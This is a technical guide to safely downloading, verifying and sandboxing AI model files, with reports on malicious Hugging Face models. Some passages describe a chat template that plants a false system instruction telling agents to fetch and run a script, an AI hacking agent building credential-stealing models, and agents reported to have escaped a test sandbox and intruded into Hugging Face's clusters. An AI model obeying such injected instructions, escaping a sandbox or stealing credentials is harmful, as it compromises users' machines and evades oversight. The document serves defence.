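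The strongest protection proposed in *Sentry* depends on hardware that the paper described in 2025 as still to come. It lists faster hashing and the connection to PyTorch as possible on existing machines. Protecting the check itself from tampering, and having the hardware prove that the check ran correctly, would require Intel's TDX Connect. Intel's existing TDX technology isolates a virtual machine from the computer that hosts it, and TDX Connect would extend that isolation to the GPU. Without it, an attacker who controls the host could interfere with the checking program or change the weights after the check. *Sentry* notes that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already offer a form of isolation, so a similar design may be possible without waiting for Intel.

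## How can downloading, checking and loading be made one indivisible step?

A matching hash is useful only if the loader reads the same bytes that the checking program hashed. No operating system can download, check and load a model in a single operation, but a program can get nearly the same protection by combining smaller steps. It downloads the files into a folder that other users can't access, checks them all there, and moves the folder into place with one rename. The final location then contains either no model or a complete, checked one. Preventing changes between the rename and the load is harder.

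### A loading procedure

The procedure below needs a manifest from a trusted source. If the publisher doesn't provide one, an organisation can write its own after reviewing a commit and use it to detect any later change. The manifest should leave out files the loader doesn't need, such as pickle copies of safetensors weights. The `store` is a folder that only one service account can write to.

```
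load_model(repository, revision, store)

 1. commit = revision, if it is a full commit hash.
    Otherwise ask the hub once which commit it refers to.
 2. manifest = trusted list of paths, sizes and SHA-256 hashes
    for this commit. Stop if there is none.
 3. final = store / (hash of the manifest).
    If final exists, go to step 10.
 4. staging = new private folder inside store, with a random name.
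 5. For each path in the manifest:
    a. Stop if the path is absolute, contains ".." or a backslash,
       or appears twice.
    b. Create the file in staging. Stop if the name is taken.
    c. Request the path at this commit and write the data to the file.
       Stop if the data exceeds the listed size.
 6. Close every file, then hash it. Stop unless all sizes and hashes
    match and staging contains no other files.
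 7. Flush the files and folders to disk.
 8. Rename staging to final, then flush store to disk.
    If another process has already created final, delete staging.
 9. Remove write permission from final and everything in it.
10. Open final, then open each file the loader needs from there.
    Stop at any link or anything that is not a regular file.
11. Read each file once into private memory and hash that copy.
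    Stop unless the hash matches the manifest.
12. Give the copy to the loader, with remote code refused,
    PyTorch's restricted loader on and network access off.
```

If any step before the rename fails, the program should delete the staging folder and report an error. It shouldn't fall back on another copy of the model.

Using one commit for every request prevents the Diffusers race. If a user asks for a branch that has moved to a new commit, step 2 finds no manifest and the load stops until someone reviews that commit. This is inconvenient, but it prevents files that changed after review from being loaded.

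Step 5a matters because a file name from a server can point outside the download folder. Hugging Face's *[v1.31.0] Custom labels for Sandboxes, More resilient downloads and more* describes such a flaw in one of the company's download functions, which on Windows could write a file elsewhere on the disk if given a name like `folder/..\..\outside.txt`. The September 2026 release rejects these names on every system.

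Developers can use Hugging Face's `snapshot_download` for steps 4 and 5 instead of writing them from scratch. It can download the files at a full commit hash into a folder they choose. According to the library's download code from July 2026, the function also creates a `.cache/huggingface/` folder inside that folder for its own records, which the program should delete before step 6. Step 6 is still necessary because the function may copy a file from the user's ordinary cache without hashing it.

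### Renames and locks

On Linux and similar systems, a rename within one filesystem is atomic. Another program that looks up the name finds the old state or the new one, never a half-finished folder. The system can't rename a folder across two filesystems, so Python's `shutil.move` copies the files instead, and other programs can see a partial copy. The procedure avoids this by putting the staging folder inside the store.

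Even with an atomic rename, a power failure can leave the file under its new name with some of its data never written to disk, so step 7 flushes the data before renaming the file.

A program that opened a staging file for writing can keep writing to it after the rename, even after step 9 removes write permission. The staging folder therefore has to be private from the moment it is created.

The procedure doesn't use a lock. If two processes load the same new model at once, both download it, one rename succeeds, and the other process deletes its copy. A lock would prevent the second download, but the files' correctness shouldn't depend on it. filelock's *Concepts and design*, the documentation for a popular Python locking package, explains that locks coordinate only programs that follow the same convention. An attacker's program can ignore the lock and write anyway.

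Locks can also fail between well-behaved programs. The bug report *transfer lock file removal bug* describes a program that deleted its lock file after each download:

1. Process A creates the lock file, locks it and starts downloading.
2. Process B opens the same lock file.
3. Process A finishes, deletes the lock file and releases the lock.
4. Process B locks the deleted file and starts downloading.
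5. Process C finds no lock file, creates a new one, locks it and starts the same download.

B and C each hold a valid lock, but on different files. In the worst case, one of them could overwrite the file the other was downloading.

### File handles and links

An attacker with disk access can put a different file under the same name or overwrite the existing file's contents. Using one file handle for both the hash and the load prevents only the first attack. Step 11 therefore reads the file once into private memory and hashes that copy.

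Many model libraries make it difficult to combine checking and loading because their `from_pretrained` functions usually take a folder name and open the files themselves. If a program hashes the files first, someone could swap them before the library opens them. PyTorch and safetensors both have lower-level functions that accept data already in memory, but a developer who uses them has to build the model separately. If a library requires a folder, the files have to be kept in storage that can't be changed.

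Refusing symbolic links prevents a folder from redirecting the loader to a file elsewhere, as in the ONNX flaws. The usual Linux option, `O_NOFOLLOW`, checks only the last part of a path, so opening `model/weights.safetensors` still follows a link if an attacker has replaced the folder `model` with one. A newer Linux function, `openat2`, can refuse symbolic links in every part of the path. Neither detects hard links, which give a file more than one name. A program can reject files with multiple names, although the hash check in this procedure would catch a wrong file anyway.

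Hugging Face's normal cache consists largely of symbolic links, so a strict ban on links would reject practically every file in it. The procedure therefore needs a folder of real files, which is another reason to download into a staging folder.

### Memory-mapped weights

Copying a 100 GB model into private memory takes time and needs 100 GB of memory. Many loaders, including those for safetensors and GGUF, can memory-map the weights instead. The operating system makes the file appear as part of the program's memory and reads each part from the disk when the program first uses it. Several processes can share one copy in memory.

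A memory-mapped file can change after the program has hashed it. For example, a program hashes the 81-byte safetensors file from earlier, whose first weight is 1, finds that the hash matches, and maps the file. Another process then overwrites bytes 65 to 68 with the encoding of 2. The next time the model uses that weight, its value is 2.

On Linux, when a program maps a weight file into memory, another process's changes to the file can show up in the mapping, even in weights the program has already read. A private mapping keeps the program's own changes out of the file, but other processes' changes can still show up in any part of the mapping that the program hasn't modified.

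The attacker needs permission to write to the file, or a handle that was already open for writing. Renaming another file over the old one has no effect on the mapping. If the program copies the weights to a GPU, later changes to the file can't affect that copy. A model on the CPU may use the mapping for as long as it runs.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
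| Private copy in memory, hashed after copying | Any later change to the file | Memory for a full copy in each process | Attackers who control the process |
| Sealed copy in memory (Linux `memfd`) | The same, for several processes at once | Memory for one copy | Mistakes by the program that makes the copy |
| Read-only permissions | Writes by other ordinary accounts | Almost none | The owner, administrators and handles already open for writing |
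| fs-verity | All writes to the file | A supported Linux filesystem | Replacement of the whole file |
| dm-verity | Changes to any file or name on the volume | A new disk image for each update | A different volume in the same place |

If four processes on one server each make a private copy of a 100 GB model, they need 400 GB of memory. Immutable storage and a shared mapping are probably better for a busy server, while a private copy works fine for a small model on a laptop.

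### Storage that the kernel checks

fs-verity is a Linux feature that seals a single file. When a program turns it on, the kernel (the core of the operating system) builds a hash tree over the file and makes the contents permanently read-only. Even an administrator can't write to the file, though anyone with access to the folder can still delete or rename it. The kernel refuses to seal a file that a program has open for writing, which solves the problem of old handles.

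From then on, the kernel checks each block as it reads it from the disk. If a block no longer matches the tree, the read fails. The check also covers memory-mapped files, where a program that touches a damaged block normally crashes. The kernel doesn't check the data again while it stays in memory.

The tree takes up little space. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes of 32 bytes, one block holds 128 hashes. A 100 GB file has about 24.4 million blocks, so the number of levels is

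⌈log₁₂₈ 24,400,000⌉ = 4,

and the tree adds about 1/127 to the file's size, or 0.8 GB.

The program should seal the file with fs-verity before checking it. If it hashes the file first, an attacker could change the file before the program seals it, and fs-verity would then preserve the altered version. Once the file is sealed, the kernel can report its digest almost immediately, without reading the whole file again. This digest differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash, so the manifest has to list it separately.

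A program that doesn't compare the digest gets much less protection. Someone who can write to the folder could replace the sealed file with another one, sealed or not, and the kernel would not reject it.

dm-verity protects a whole read-only disk volume, including the names and folders on it. An organisation can put its approved models into one disk image and give each server the image's root hash. Changing a single configuration file means building a new image and distributing a new root hash. This suits a fixed set of production models better than a researcher who tries several new ones a day.

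Both features depend on the kernel, so neither stops an attacker who has taken control of it. Most organisations will probably gain more from a store that only one account can write to, because many current caches belong to the same account that runs the models. fs-verity is worth adding if the servers already run a supported filesystem.

### What the Hugging Face cache checks

The cache that Transformers and Diffusers use already has several parts of this procedure. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes its layout:

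- `blobs/` holds the files, and the name of each file is its expected hash. Large files use SHA-256 and small ones, such as configuration files and Python code, usually use Git's SHA-1.
- `snapshots/` has one folder per commit, containing links to the blobs. Two commits with the same weights link to one blob.
- `refs/` holds a small text file for each branch or tag, with the commit it last referred to.
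- `.locks/` holds the lock files.

Naming a file after its hash saves space, but a program must still hash the contents to confirm that they match the name. The documented method for finding a file reads the commit from `refs/`, or uses the one the user gave, and tests only whether the path exists in that commit's snapshot, so it accepts an altered file with the right name.

The table shows what Hugging Face checked in the July 2026 download code. The Python Package Index page for Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub* library lists a newer version, 2.2.0, from October 8, so some details may have changed.

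| Situation | What the library checks | Does it hash the contents? |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot already has the file | Whether the path exists | No |
| A new commit uses a blob that is already on disk | Whether the blob's path exists | No |
| Ordinary HTTP download | The file's size | No |
| Download through Xet, the hub's newer storage system | Passes the expected hash and size to a separate package, `hf_xet` | Only if `hf_xet` does so |
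| A folder chosen by the user has a large file but no usable record of its download | The file's SHA-256 hash | Yes, before reusing it |

The size check catches interrupted downloads but not deliberate changes that keep the size the same, such as replacing the 1 in the 81-byte example file with a 2. An encrypted connection stops an ordinary network attacker from making that change, but not a compromised mirror or a company proxy that decrypts traffic. The library doesn't start HTTP downloads of files over 50 GB, so the largest models use another route. A hash check would be simple to add, and hf-fetch-model, a third-party download program written in Rust, already has a function for it.

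The second row of the table means one altered blob can affect several commits. If the publisher releases a new version with the same weights, the library links the new snapshot to the altered blob, so a user who updates as a precaution still gets the altered weights.

Downloading a file by branch name could also store it under the wrong commit. The library makes one request for the file's details and another for its contents. If the server redirects the first request to a fixed copy, the library downloads that copy. Otherwise, it uses the branch name again for the second request. If the branch has moved between the two requests and the new file is the same size, the library would store the new file under the old commit. Requesting the file by its full commit hash prevents this.

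The Python code and the documentation also differ in how they handle missing files. The cache keeps empty marker files in `.no_exist/` to record which optional files a commit doesn't have. The documented method looks for the real file first, while the Python function `try_to_load_from_cache` looks for the marker first. If the cache contains both, a program that follows the documentation finds the file, but the Python function treats it as missing. This could matter if a loader loads a pickle file instead when it can't find the safetensors weights, though it would take an attacker with write access or a damaged cache to create the conflict. The documentation lists programs in seven languages that share this layout, so there may be other differences.

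### What `hf cache verify` adds

In November 2025, Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.1.0* introduced `hf cache verify`, a command that fetches the list of files in one revision from the hub, hashes the contents of the local copies and reports any that don't match. According to hanouticelina (2025), the developer who wrote the command, it uses SHA-256 or Git's SHA-1, depending on the file.

The command is good at finding damaged or altered files, but a user has to run it separately. A file can change between the check and the next load, or during the check itself. The developer had included code to handle files being deleted or replaced during the check. A reviewer advised removing it because "we can safely assume" that nobody would be modifying the files at the same time. That assumption is reasonable for a tool meant to find accidental damage, but an attacker on a shared machine might change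 a file while the check is running.

According to Hugging Face's instructions, the check gives only a warning by default when files are missing or don't belong to the commit. A planted `None.py`, like the one in the Diffusers flaw, would therefore not make it fail. Users can make it fail in these cases with `--fail-on-missing-files` and `--fail-on-extra-files`. They should also give the full commit hash, because the command otherwise checks the `main` branch.

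The expected hashes come from the hub, so a manifest from a separate source gives better protection. If none is available, running the command on the staging folder at step 6 with both options on is a reasonable substitute.

### What changed for concurrent downloads in 2026

Until June 2026, the library used a lock to keep two processes from writing to the same partial download. Hugging Face's *[v1.18.0] Unified file copying, web URL support, and storage usage* reported that on some network filesystems, including Lustre and GPFS, which are common in research computing, every process that requested the lock appeared to get it. Several downloads could then add data to the same unfinished file and silently corrupt the cache.

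Version 1.18.0 gives each download its own temporary file and renames it into place once the download is complete. The lock now only saves bandwidth. However, users can no longer resume a failed download, which was previously possible only without Xet.

The change makes each file appear all at once, but it doesn't check the file's hash. A hash check before the rename would have reported the earlier corruption as an error and also caught deliberate changes.

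The snapshot as a whole still isn't atomic. The library records the new commit in `refs/` before it downloads the file, and it adds files to the snapshot one at a time, so a process that loads the model offline during an update may find only some of the files. Many simultaneous calls to `snapshot_download` for the same repository could also interfere with each other when writing the branch record. Hugging Face reported that users had seen this in vLLM and that version 1.31.0 of the library fixed it by writing the record to a temporary file and renaming it.

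Other download programs have needed similar fixes. HfHub's *Changelog* (2026) records that this Elixir client used to leave empty files in the cache after failed downloads. Since May, the client has downloaded files under a temporary name first and replaced any empty files it finds.

### Shared caches

Research groups often share one cache to avoid storing the same large model many times. If every user can write to it, any of them can change what the others load. By Bishop and Dilger's rule, write access to one folder on the path is enough to do this.

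A safer arrangement is to let one service account download and check models and give everyone else read-only access. The July 2026 code supports this for pinned commits, because it writes nothing when the file is already in the snapshot. Requesting a file by branch name may fail in a read-only cache, because the library tries to update `refs/` whenever the branch has moved.

Even when only one person uses a cache, any program that person runs can usually write to it. The library gives downloaded files the normal permissions for new files and doesn't make them read-only. In its download guide, Hugging Face only tells users not to modify the files, to avoid corrupting the cache.

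Old versions also stay in the cache after an update, as Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains. An administrator who learns of a malicious commit therefore has to delete it from every cache, even if the publisher has removed it from the hub.

Checking the snapshot doesn't protect remote code, because Transformers copies the Python files to a module cache and imports them from there. Python may also run a saved compiled version of a file instead of the reviewed source. Anyone who has to allow remote code should start with an empty, private module cache.

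### Container images

An organisation can download and check a model while building a container image, so that the finished image includes the model. Containers then start without contacting the hub, which avoids the repeated first downloads that make automated systems vulnerable to races.

A container image has a tag, which can be moved to a different image, and a digest, which is a hash that covers its contents. Deploying by digest keeps both the model and the versions of the libraries that load it from changing between deployments. Container software normally checks the digest when it downloads the image, but it doesn't check the unpacked files again each time a container starts, so someone with administrator access to the host could change them after the download.

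The model folder should be read-only inside the container. If an operator mounts a writable shared cache over that folder, the container loads whatever is in the cache, and the image's digest no longer covers the model files.

Large models make images slow to build and distribute. Putting the checked models on a separate read-only volume avoids this, but the organisation then has to pin the volume as well as the image.

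### Internal mirrors

Many companies send model downloads through an internal mirror. The mirror protects them from deleted repositories and reused account names, and it can block unapproved models. Users may not have to change their code. With JFrog's Artifactory, for example, users can follow JFrog's instructions and set the `HF_ENDPOINT` environment variable to the mirror's address.

After that, the mirror provides everything the library compares: the commit, the expected hash, the size and the file. A compromised mirror can return a false file with a matching hash, even for a pinned commit. Running `hf cache verify` through the same mirror would presumably not detect the false file, since the hashes would also come from the mirror. Any program that can set the variable can redirect the user's downloads to another server.

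A mirror should import each model by its full commit hash, check it against the manifest once and never change it afterwards. The servers that load the model should get the manifest by another route, for example with the application's own code. An attacker would then have to compromise both the mirror and the deployment system.

### What each step protects against

The numbers in brackets refer to the procedure above.

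| Step | Attack it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Use one commit for every request (1) | A branch that moves during the load | A malicious commit, or a server that returns the wrong files |
| Compare everything with a trusted manifest (2, 6) | Files that a hub, mirror or proxy has changed, added or removed | A harmful model that the publisher or reviewer approved |
| Download to a private folder (4) | Changes by other users before the check | Programs running under the same account, and administrators |
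| Check the paths and create only new files (5) | Names or planted links that lead outside the folder | Malicious contents in a file with a proper name |
| Flush to disk and rename (7, 8) | Loading a partly downloaded model | An attacker who can write to the store |
| Remove write permission (9) | Later changes by other ordinary accounts | The owner, administrators and handles already open for writing |
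| Seal with fs-verity or dm-verity (optional) | Changes to the stored data, even by someone who edits the disk directly | A compromised kernel, or a replacement whose digest nobody checks |
| Open each file once and refuse links (10) | Replaced files and redirected paths | New data written into the same file |
| Hash a private copy and load that copy (11, 12) | Any change to the file on disk, before or after the hash | Malicious code in an approved file, flaws in the loader, and changes in GPU memory |

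## What have real attacks done, and what limits the damage once code runs?

A file can pass every check in the loading procedure and still contain malicious code, because the publisher put it there or a reviewer missed it. Confirmed cases are rare among the millions of models on the hubs, and most of the attackers used simpler methods than exploiting the flaws described above. The harm such code can do depends largely on what the loading program can access, such as passwords, the network and other people's files.

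### How many malicious models are there?

Published counts range from a single model to tens of thousands, mainly because sources count different things. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported the largest count, about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face by April 2025. An issue is a scanner's warning, and one harmless model can produce several.

Few warnings about risky code turn out to be real attacks. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-month check of a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The first filter found 4,639 uses of risky functions and features in models and dataset-loading scripts. About 91% were calls to `getattr`, and the researchers found no malicious ones among them. After tracing what the suspicious code did and reviewing it by hand, they identified 91 models and nine dataset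 scripts as malicious, though some of these were harmless demonstrations by other researchers.

Düzgün found only five malicious models in a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on November 26, 2026. The scan looked for harmful chat templates and for programs hidden in GGUF files. Only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*).

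| Source | What it checked | What it counted | Result | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 705,991 models, up to July 2024 | Models with malicious code, including demonstrations | 91 | Models with restricted access, and GGUF templates |
| Protect AI | Models on Hugging Face up to April 2025 | Scanner warnings | 352,000 in 51,700 models | Attacks its rules don't cover |
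| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from repositories last updated in 2025 | Files that misbehaved during loading, confirmed by hand | 23 | Attacks that start after loading |
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories on one day in November 2026 | GGUF models with a harmful template or a hidden program | 5 | Malicious pickles, and repositories already removed |

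The first and last rows count different file types, so they don't show that malicious models have become rarer. Zhao and colleagues assumed that GGUF files were safe, so their method would have missed all five of Düzgün's models. Düzgün's count leaves out pickle and Keras files, which made up all 91 of the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found.

Even counts of dangerous chat templates can differ. Ecosyste.ms lists a check of more than 116,000 GGUF models that found one dangerous template, which a researcher had made as a demonstration. *Canary*, a personal project, reports 24 malicious templates in 185,000 models. The first check looked for templates that could run code on the user's machine, while *Canary* looked for templates that secretly change what the model is told. *Canary*'s page has no date, so some of its 24 may have disappeared before Düzgün's scan.

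A count of repositories is also a poor measure of how many people are at risk. In May 2026, a single malicious repository reached Hugging Face's top trending list with over 200,000 downloads, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). It imitated an OpenAI model, copied the description almost word for word and included a script that downloaded a password stealer onto Windows machines. The attack needed no flaw in any loader because users ran the script themselves, so safetensors weights and a restricted loader would not have protected anyone who followed the instructions.

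### A program that waited for its trigger

Düzgün's five models came from two accounts. One, Mir2k, was new in November 2026 and had 14 repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to come out soon. On November 22 and 24, the account uploaded two GGUF models advertised as uncensored. Each file had a Windows program stored after the weights. Loaders don't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. Their chat templates contained nothing malicious.

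On November 26, the account replaced both templates. The new ones added a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. The program could then steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency.

Models downloaded on November 25 therefore contain the hidden program but no trigger, while those downloaded after the change contain both. For early users, updating the model was more dangerous than the original download. A user who read the template on November 25 would have found nothing wrong with it, which is the same weakness as reviewing a model on Monday and loading it by branch name on Friday.

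Pinning the earlier commit would have excluded the trigger, but the pinned file would still have contained the program. A reviewer who recorded the file's hash would have approved the program along with the weights. The reviewer would have had to check for data after the last tensor to find the program before November 26.

The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. It published three identical models whose template checked the user's latest message for an ordinary phrase, "What is". When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. This could work without the user copying anything, if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

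Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times by November 27. Düzgün's headline calls these downloads victims, but the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of infections is unknown but probably much lower, because loading a model wasn't enough to infect a computer. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories by the end of November. That didn't remove the copies people already had, and KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's library on November 29.

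ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live files. Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick, and one of the Mir2k models had nine billion parameters, which would take up about 4.5 GB at four bits each. Users of llama.cpp can protect themselves from the template in the model by supplying a reviewed one in a separate file, which the program uses instead.

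### An AI agent that robbed itself

On November 24, two days before Düzgün's scan, the security company JFrog found a new Hugging Face account publishing models that stole credentials. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation. The first model was presented as a version of Llama 3.2, but its files contained an attack instead of weights. The same theft could start through remote code, two malicious pickle files, or a chat template designed to escape its restricted engine.

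Fourteen seconds after the upload, the attack ran on the machine that had created it. It collected that machine's secrets and posted them to Hugging Face, where JFrog found an API key, a database password and a list of tasks. These showed that the attack was written by ARTEX, an AI agent built for hacking that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog couldn't identify the person directing it.

The agent then uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a library loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first model, it published a second one with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for this model because pickle scanners had nothing to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

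Default settings would have stopped all three attack routes in the first model. Transformers blocks the remote code and renders templates in a restricted engine, and PyTorch's restricted loader blocks the pickles. The users at risk were those who had turned a protection off or whose inference server rendered templates without restrictions. The agent's speed is more worrying than its technique, since it produced a different attack within hours of the first.

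The malicious code used an embedded access token to upload the stolen data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, a destination the victim's firewall would probably allow. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, had described another attacker who kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A company that lets its servers contact Hugging Face should therefore allow downloads and block uploads.

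### Has anyone used the Diffusers race?

There appears to be no public report of an attack using the Diffusers race condition (CVE-2026-45804), though such an attack would be hard to notice. None of the campaigns above needed it. An attacker who can persuade people to run a script or copy a command has little reason to target a half-second window.

The race would be most useful against careful users who refuse remote code and load only well-known models, so the attacker would first need control of a trusted account. The Mir2k account used a slower version of the same idea, publishing a clean template first and replacing it once people had begun to download the model.

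### What one malicious dataset reached in July 2026

An attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of what can happen when malicious code runs without enough containment. According to the company's statement of July 16, 2026, a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the service that processes uploaded datasets. One was in a loader that ran code supplied with the dataset, and the other was in how the service handled a template in the dataset's configuration. Both let the attacker's code run on a worker, one of the machines that process the datasets.

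The intruder then gained control of the underlying server, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters (groups of servers managed together), and used them to enter several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion, in which Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 actions. SC Media UK's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* later identified its source.

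The first step had been seen before. Two years earlier, Zhao and colleagues had found nine malicious dataset scripts. At the time, Hugging Face's library still ran such scripts by default, though the company was planning to require the user's permission first. That requirement doesn't help a service that has to process whatever strangers upload, so the service has to assume that some uploads will be malicious.

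The worker probably held little of value to the intruder, and most of the damage came from what it could reach. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, argues that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and should protect it like a build server, a machine that automatically runs developers' code. The comparison is useful because companies already know that build servers run code they haven't reviewed.

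Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also introduced stricter rules for what may run on its clusters. These may matter more in the long run because they could also limit an attack through an undiscovered weakness.

### Loading a model in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that restricts what a program can reach. For model loading, the most useful arrangement is to split the work among three programs, so that the one that may run malicious code has almost nothing to steal or damage:

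1. The first program downloads the files at a pinned commit and checks them against the manifest. It has network access, but it never opens a pickle or imports code from the repository.
2. The second program runs in the sandbox under its own account. It gets a read-only copy of the files and an empty output folder, loads the model, and writes the tensors to a safetensors file. If it exceeds a limit on time, memory or disk space, the sandbox stops it.
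3. The third program runs outside the sandbox and treats the output as a file from a stranger. It accepts a single regular safetensors file, compares the names, shapes and number types of the tensors with those expected for this kind of model, and rejects anything else. It then records the file's hash and moves the file to the store.

The sandbox should export only numbers. If it could also export a pickle, a configuration file or a chat template, malicious code inside the sandbox could write an attack into that file, which would run later on a machine with more access. The model's other files should come from a reviewed copy.

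The table shows what the second program should do without, and which attacks the restriction would have limited.

| What the sandbox withholds | What malicious code can't do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords, access tokens and cloud credentials | Log in to other systems | The AI agent's models, which searched for such secrets |
| Outgoing network connections | Send data out or fetch another program | The fake OpenAI repository, whose script downloaded a password stealer |
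| Write access to shared caches and users' folders | Plant files that other programs will load | A laboratory attack that created a Python file for other programs to import |
| Control of the host | Move to other machines | The July intrusion at Hugging Face |

Operators can easily overlook the secrets a running program can reach. A new process normally inherits its parent's environment variables, which often include access tokens. Kubernetes, which many companies use to manage containers, may automatically place a credential in each container. On a cloud server, a program can often request credentials from an internal network address, so blocking only the public internet may leave that route open.

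Sandboxes also vary in strength. A separate user account protects other people's files but leaves the program with ordinary access to the operating system. A container hides more of the machine but shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let an attacker escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is a better choice for pickle files from strangers. Conversion doesn't need a GPU, so the operator can leave it and its complicated driver software out of the virtual machine.

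Sandboxing a conversion is practical because the job is short and needs no network connection. A model that depends on remote code is harder to contain because that code has to be present whenever the model runs, so the sandbox has to stay in place for as long as the model is in use. The sandbox can accept requests from users but should block outgoing connections. An agent that needs the internet should be able to reach only approved addresses, with uploads blocked wherever possible.

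### Watching what a model does

A sandbox limits the damage, but it doesn't reveal that an attack has taken place. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (June 2026) proposes monitoring the model as it runs. Its system, MOAT, relies on most models needing very little from the operating system. During loading, a PyTorch model has to read its own file and reserve memory, but it doesn't need to start another program or contact a server.

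The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, recorded what the models did, and checked each new kind of action by hand before allowing it. This produced a separate list of 4 to 21 permitted actions for each combination of library and phase. When MOAT tests a model, it completes the library's routine setup before it starts monitoring. It then pauses the program at every request to the operating system and reports any request that is not on the relevant list as suspicious.

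The MOAT tests covered only loading and inference, not training. MOAT caught all 31 test attacks, 22 of which took effect during loading and nine during inference. Four of the attacks used a Keras weakness that wasn't yet public. The tests ran with protections such as PyTorch's restricted loader turned off, so MOAT had to detect attacks that the library would otherwise have blocked.

In the larger test, MOAT examined 77,974 files from Hugging Face as they loaded, and it flagged 23. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They didn't check the other 77,951 files by hand, so the number of attacks MOAT missed is unknown. The test also left out about 12% of the files they had collected, because these needed extra software to load, and it didn't cover inference.

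The third test used 334 models from the collection that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall. The result depends on what counts as malicious:

| Tool | Missed, MOAT team's labels | Missed, earlier labels | False alarms, earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT | 0% | 26.2% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 0% | 0% | 20.5% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 0% | 0% | 37.8% |
| ModelTracer | 28.8% | 47.5% | 0.4% |

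The difference comes from 21 models that the team relabelled as harmless. Eighteen only evaluated a short piece of text as code, typically to print a message, and the other three failed or did nothing by themselves. These files could run whatever code their creators chose, and a defender would want to know that before loading the next version, even though printing a message doesn't damage a computer. MOAT classifies a file by what its code did on one occasion, while PickleBall and the restricted loader reject the file because it refers to a function it shouldn't need.

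The delay is small enough for routine scanning. On a laptop, preparation took 0.1 to 2.3 seconds, and monitoring added at most about 3.2 seconds. The time added to loading grows with file size, so the delay would be longer for a very large model. The researchers estimate that an experienced analyst could add support for another library in one or two working days.

MOAT has no defence against code that detects the monitoring or waits until it ends. The researchers knew of no malicious models that do this, but such tricks are common in other malware. The Windows program in the Mir2k files, for example, checked for analysis tools before it continued. The test version of MOAT also records forbidden actions without blocking them, so it should run inside a sandbox.

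MOAT would probably not have flagged the Mir2k models, because their files did nothing unusual during loading or inference. The harmful command ran only when a person copied it into another program.

### What isolation cannot stop

A sandbox controls what a program can reach, but people and other programs still use the model's output. If an attacker has replaced the weights, the model may give wrong medical advice or write insecure code without breaking any of the sandbox's rules. MOAT treats these attacks as out of scope because they don't touch the host system.

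Converting a model in a sandbox doesn't protect the weights from a pickle that alters them as it loads, as in the Sleepy Pickle attack. For an ordinary PyTorch checkpoint, the third program can partly address this by comparing the raw numbers in the checkpoint's `data/` folder with the exported tensors, without opening the pickle. This should reveal changed weights as long as the conversion keeps the same number type and order. It wouldn't reveal a pickle that swapped the names of two tensors of the same size, or weights that were harmful from the start.

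A sandbox doesn't stop harmful chat templates either. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* recommends comparing each GGUF template with the developer's original. This would have exposed both November campaigns, though in Mir2k's case only after the templates changed.

The sandbox can also fail. The agents behind the July intrusion had escaped from one, according to SC Media UK, so an organisation shouldn't keep its most valuable credentials on the same host, even outside the sandbox.

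Isolation is weakest for AI agents because they need access to be useful. The operator can limit the harm by giving an agent only the tools its task requires and having a person approve each command. Approval helps only if the person understands the command, and the Mir2k attack depended on people running a command they did not understand.
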